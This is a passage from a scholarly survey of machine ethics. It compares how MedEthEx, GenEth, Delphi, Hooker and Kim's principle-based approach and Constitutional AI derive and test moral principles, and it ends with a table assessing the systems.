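The agent adopts "always accept" and then gives up its verdicts on the cancer patient and the patient who may be depressed. MedEthEx could never give up verdicts like this. Here the change looks like a mistake, because a neat rule has overridden two sensible judgements. The outcome also depends on the weights. With 0.50 for systematicity and 0.15 for faithfulness, the agent reverses only one of the two verdicts, picked at random, and ends up with a rule and a verdict that contradict each other, which Beisbart and colleagues do not count as an equilibrium.

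If the pool also includes MedEthEx's learned rule, the agent adopts it, because the rule implies all four original verdicts. The agent then keeps every verdict and reaches a score of 1. The model doesn't generate principles; it evaluates those that a person or a learner like GenEth has already proposed. Because it counts sentences and ignores their length, it treats the learned rule, with its four alternative conditions, as no more complicated than "always accept". Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool, but in this example that could exclude the right one. They also note that the model gives all commitments equal weight, although a person may be far surer of one verdict than another, and say that this would be easy to change.

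Beisbart and colleagues tested the process on a topic with seven sentences. From 500 random starting points, it reached the best possible score 95% of the time. In 75% of those successes, the theory implied all the agent's commitments and nothing else, which they call full equilibrium. With 500 random choices of weights, the figures were 88% and 65%. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium merely preserves people's prejudices. Whether it does so in this model depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and they leave open whether the method, the topic or the individual should determine the weights.

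Later simulations tested whether people with different starting commitments would reach the same equilibrium. About half of the 26,000 combinations of random logical relations and random starting commitments led to at least one full equilibrium. When two agents started with different commitments on the same topic and each reached exactly one full equilibrium, it was the same one in 27% of pairs. Agents did move closer together, as the share of pairs whose commitments could be pooled without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. In a smaller set of topics, a median of 870 different starting points led to 22 end points, though every sentence in the pool was included in some end points and negated in others. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) is more pessimistic about whole communities, which rarely settled on a few shared equilibria even when each member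 reached one.

Two teams of ethicists could each train a program, adjust principles and verdicts until they fit perfectly, and still disagree with each other, so fit alone would not show which team was right.

### Principles without intuitions

Hooker and Kim would not use ethicists' intuitions to settle the matter, because they doubt that ethicists judge better than other people. They also find it odd to build human moral error into autonomous cars when one reason for building the cars is that people make mistakes. They add that a machine trained on consensus has no guidance where consensus is lacking and, because not choosing is also a choice, may have to act anyway.

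*Taking Principles Seriously* strengthens the case by citing several studies in which irrelevant factors and biases affected professional ethicists' judgements as much as lay people's. This is more direct evidence than Hooker and Kim had in 2018. The paper also argues that the approach is circular, because developers need principles to tell which training judgements are biased and so cannot get those principles from the same judgements. It also warns against deriving an "ought" from an "is", since many people approving of an action does not make it right.

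The objection that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" applies better to Delphi than to GenEth. Delphi's training data record what crowdworkers thought, whereas an ethicist who enters a case in GenEth asserts that one action is better than another. That assertion is already a claim about what ought to be done, so the only doubt is whether it is true.

Hooker and Kim want to derive principles from the idea that people act for reasons. An action plan has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Someone who takes the reasons to justify an action must accept that they justify it for anyone else in the same position. This leads to their generalisation principle, under which a plan with reasons C and action A is acceptable for agent a only if

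◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

In words, the agent a can rationally believe (◇) that it is physically possible (P) for the reasons to apply and for a to act on them while everyone else adopts the same plan. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails the test.

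Another principle forbids interfering with other people's ethical action plans without their informed consent, and a further one requires choosing the remaining action with the greatest expected benefit. *Taking Principles Seriously* then gives machine learning a limited role. If an ambulance driver plans to use the siren on every trip to save time, the plan is acceptable only if sirens would still work when all ambulances did so. Data can help to show whether they would, because that depends on how other drivers would react.

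The Andersons' approach and Hooker and Kim's give opposite answers to one of the Andersons' own cases. A patient refuses a drug of small benefit, and the ethicist's verdict was not to notify the overseer. Hooker and Kim reply that a report doesn't interfere with anything the patient plans to do. He may prefer that nobody knew, but they don't count a preference as an action plan. Since notifying brings more benefit, they favour it under their principles. If the patient would lose some privilege because of a report, he would need to have given informed consent to that rule beforehand.

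Appealing to the ethicists' verdict would beg the question here, because the standard itself is in dispute. But Hooker and Kim still rely partly on intuition. Their objection about the innocent manager who goes to prison for the sake of 10,000 shareholders persuades largely because readers already judge that outcome to be wrong. *Taking Principles Seriously* does not defend its three principles, and one of its examples can also be tested against intuition. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely. Braking is acceptable because the driver can rationally believe that a rear-end crash might be avoided, even if avoiding it is improbable, whereas failing to brake is sure to injure the pedestrian. The same reasoning would apply if the vehicle behind were a full minibus and a crash were very likely, and readers who find this troubling are using an intuition about a case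 to question a principle.

People also have to describe the reasons correctly. An ambulance driver who puts on the siren because he is late to meet his boss in heavy traffic could claim his plan is harmless because that situation is rare. Hooker and Kim answer that the plan must state his reasons as generally as he really holds them. If he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his true reason is that he is in a hurry, and the plan fails. They rely on human judgement to find the correct description.

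The Andersons would probably appeal first to expertise, which they describe in a passage quoted by Hooker and Kim as "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". They also think that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. Where ethicists do disagree, GenEth can help show whether they differ over which features are relevant, the degree to which a feature is present, or how important it is. An adviser such as MedEthEx can also leave the decision to its user, but a self-driving car about to hit someone has no user to consult.

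### Constitutions and case law

The same dispute arises over language models. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes judging a model's principles by how developers arrived at them as well as by the model's answers. Under wide reflective equilibrium, developers would discard judgements that people made in haste or out of self-interest, then test the remaining judgements and the principles against theories from fields such as psychology. Research on how wording sways people could then count against a judgement, which partly answers Hooker and Kim's complaint.

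Brophy finds that Constitutional AI resembles this process but treats its constitution as fixed, so that principles correct the model's answers and nothing corrects the principles. MAC, the program that edits its rules for tagging private information, does revise them, though it never questions the labels that people gave. (Brophy also classes MedEthEx among systems with hand-coded rules, although it learned its rule from cases.)

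Wide equilibrium only helps if the background theories have support independent of the moral judgements they are meant to check. A developer who used one language model to judge the cases, draft the principles and summarise the relevant psychology would risk losing that independence, since the three outputs might fit together because they shared the same error.

Courts offer another model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares Constitutional AI with Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret the law through the principles that best justify it. It compares alignment methods that work from stored cases with Cass Sunstein's view of law as reasoning by analogy, in which judges can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory.

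Past legal decisions often support several rules equally well. A judge then chooses among them on grounds such as justice or good policy, and gives reasons that later courts can examine. MedEthEx's program chose among the rules that fitted its cases by preferring those that constrained few duties. This preference is sensible, but it is not a moral reason to choose a rule, which is a weakness of rule learning. Reflective equilibrium allows earlier judgments to be revised, while a judge usually has to follow a precedent even when she thinks it was wrong. Following precedent makes decisions predictable but keeps some mistakes.

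Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, discuss models that do the work of doctors, lawyers or translators. Professional duties, such as a lawyer's partisanship for a client, can conflict with general morality, and a model's answer reflects some balance between the two. To find that balance, they propose giving the model a series of slightly different scenarios. A tester might describe a patient who asks for confidentiality, then raise the danger to other people step by step until the model advises disclosure. This would reveal more than a set of unrelated questions because it would show when one consideration outweighs another for the model. The ethicists who graded Truth-Teller found that it lacked this kind of "what if" question. The tester would still have to decide whether the model changed its advice at the right point,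 and Asscher and Musolesi acknowledge that such evaluations are partly subjective.

### The systems compared

The table assesses the main systems on the Andersons' four criteria and on Arnold and Scheutz's demand for explicit norms. The evidence on agreement is hard to compare between systems because some were tested against the judgments of ethicists, some against those of crowds, and one against those of a judge programmed by the system's own designer.

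| System | Consistency | Completeness | Practicality | Agreement with verdicts | Explicit norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Always favours exactly one action | All 18 cases of one dilemma | Someone must score three duties | All 14 new cases, by its designers' account | Yes |
| GenEth's driving principle | Can favour both actions | Leaves some conflicts between duties open | Someone must score five duties | A majority of five ethicists on every driving question | Yes |
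| Eldercare robot | A single ranking in one worked example, a tie in another | Six actions | Ran on simulated and real robots | No figures | Yes, but the scoring is only implicit |
| SIROCCO | Gives no verdicts | Gives no verdicts | Someone must write each case as a timeline | Found relevant provisions and precedents better than methods without its links | Precedents and code provisions |
| Customer-service chatbot | Judges one reply at a time | Allows any reply that no rule forbids | Someone must enter the facts | Fits a handful of training labels | Yes |
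| Delphi | Prone to contradictions | Almost any short description | Takes ordinary English | 92.8% of new crowd judgements | No |
| Bauer's utilitarian agent | The calculator settles conflicts between rules | Only with enough time and information | Exact calculation may take too long | No working version | Yes, in its stored rules |
| Reason-based agent | Opposite priorities can cancel its duties | Chooses at random between unranked duties | Learns from simple objections | Recovered a programmed judge's two rules and their ranking | Yes |
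| Inverse Constitutional AI | Principles can conflict, and executors differ on the result | Depends on the executor | Needs no scoring by hand | About 65% of new choices with a language model as executor | Yes, but models interpret them differently |
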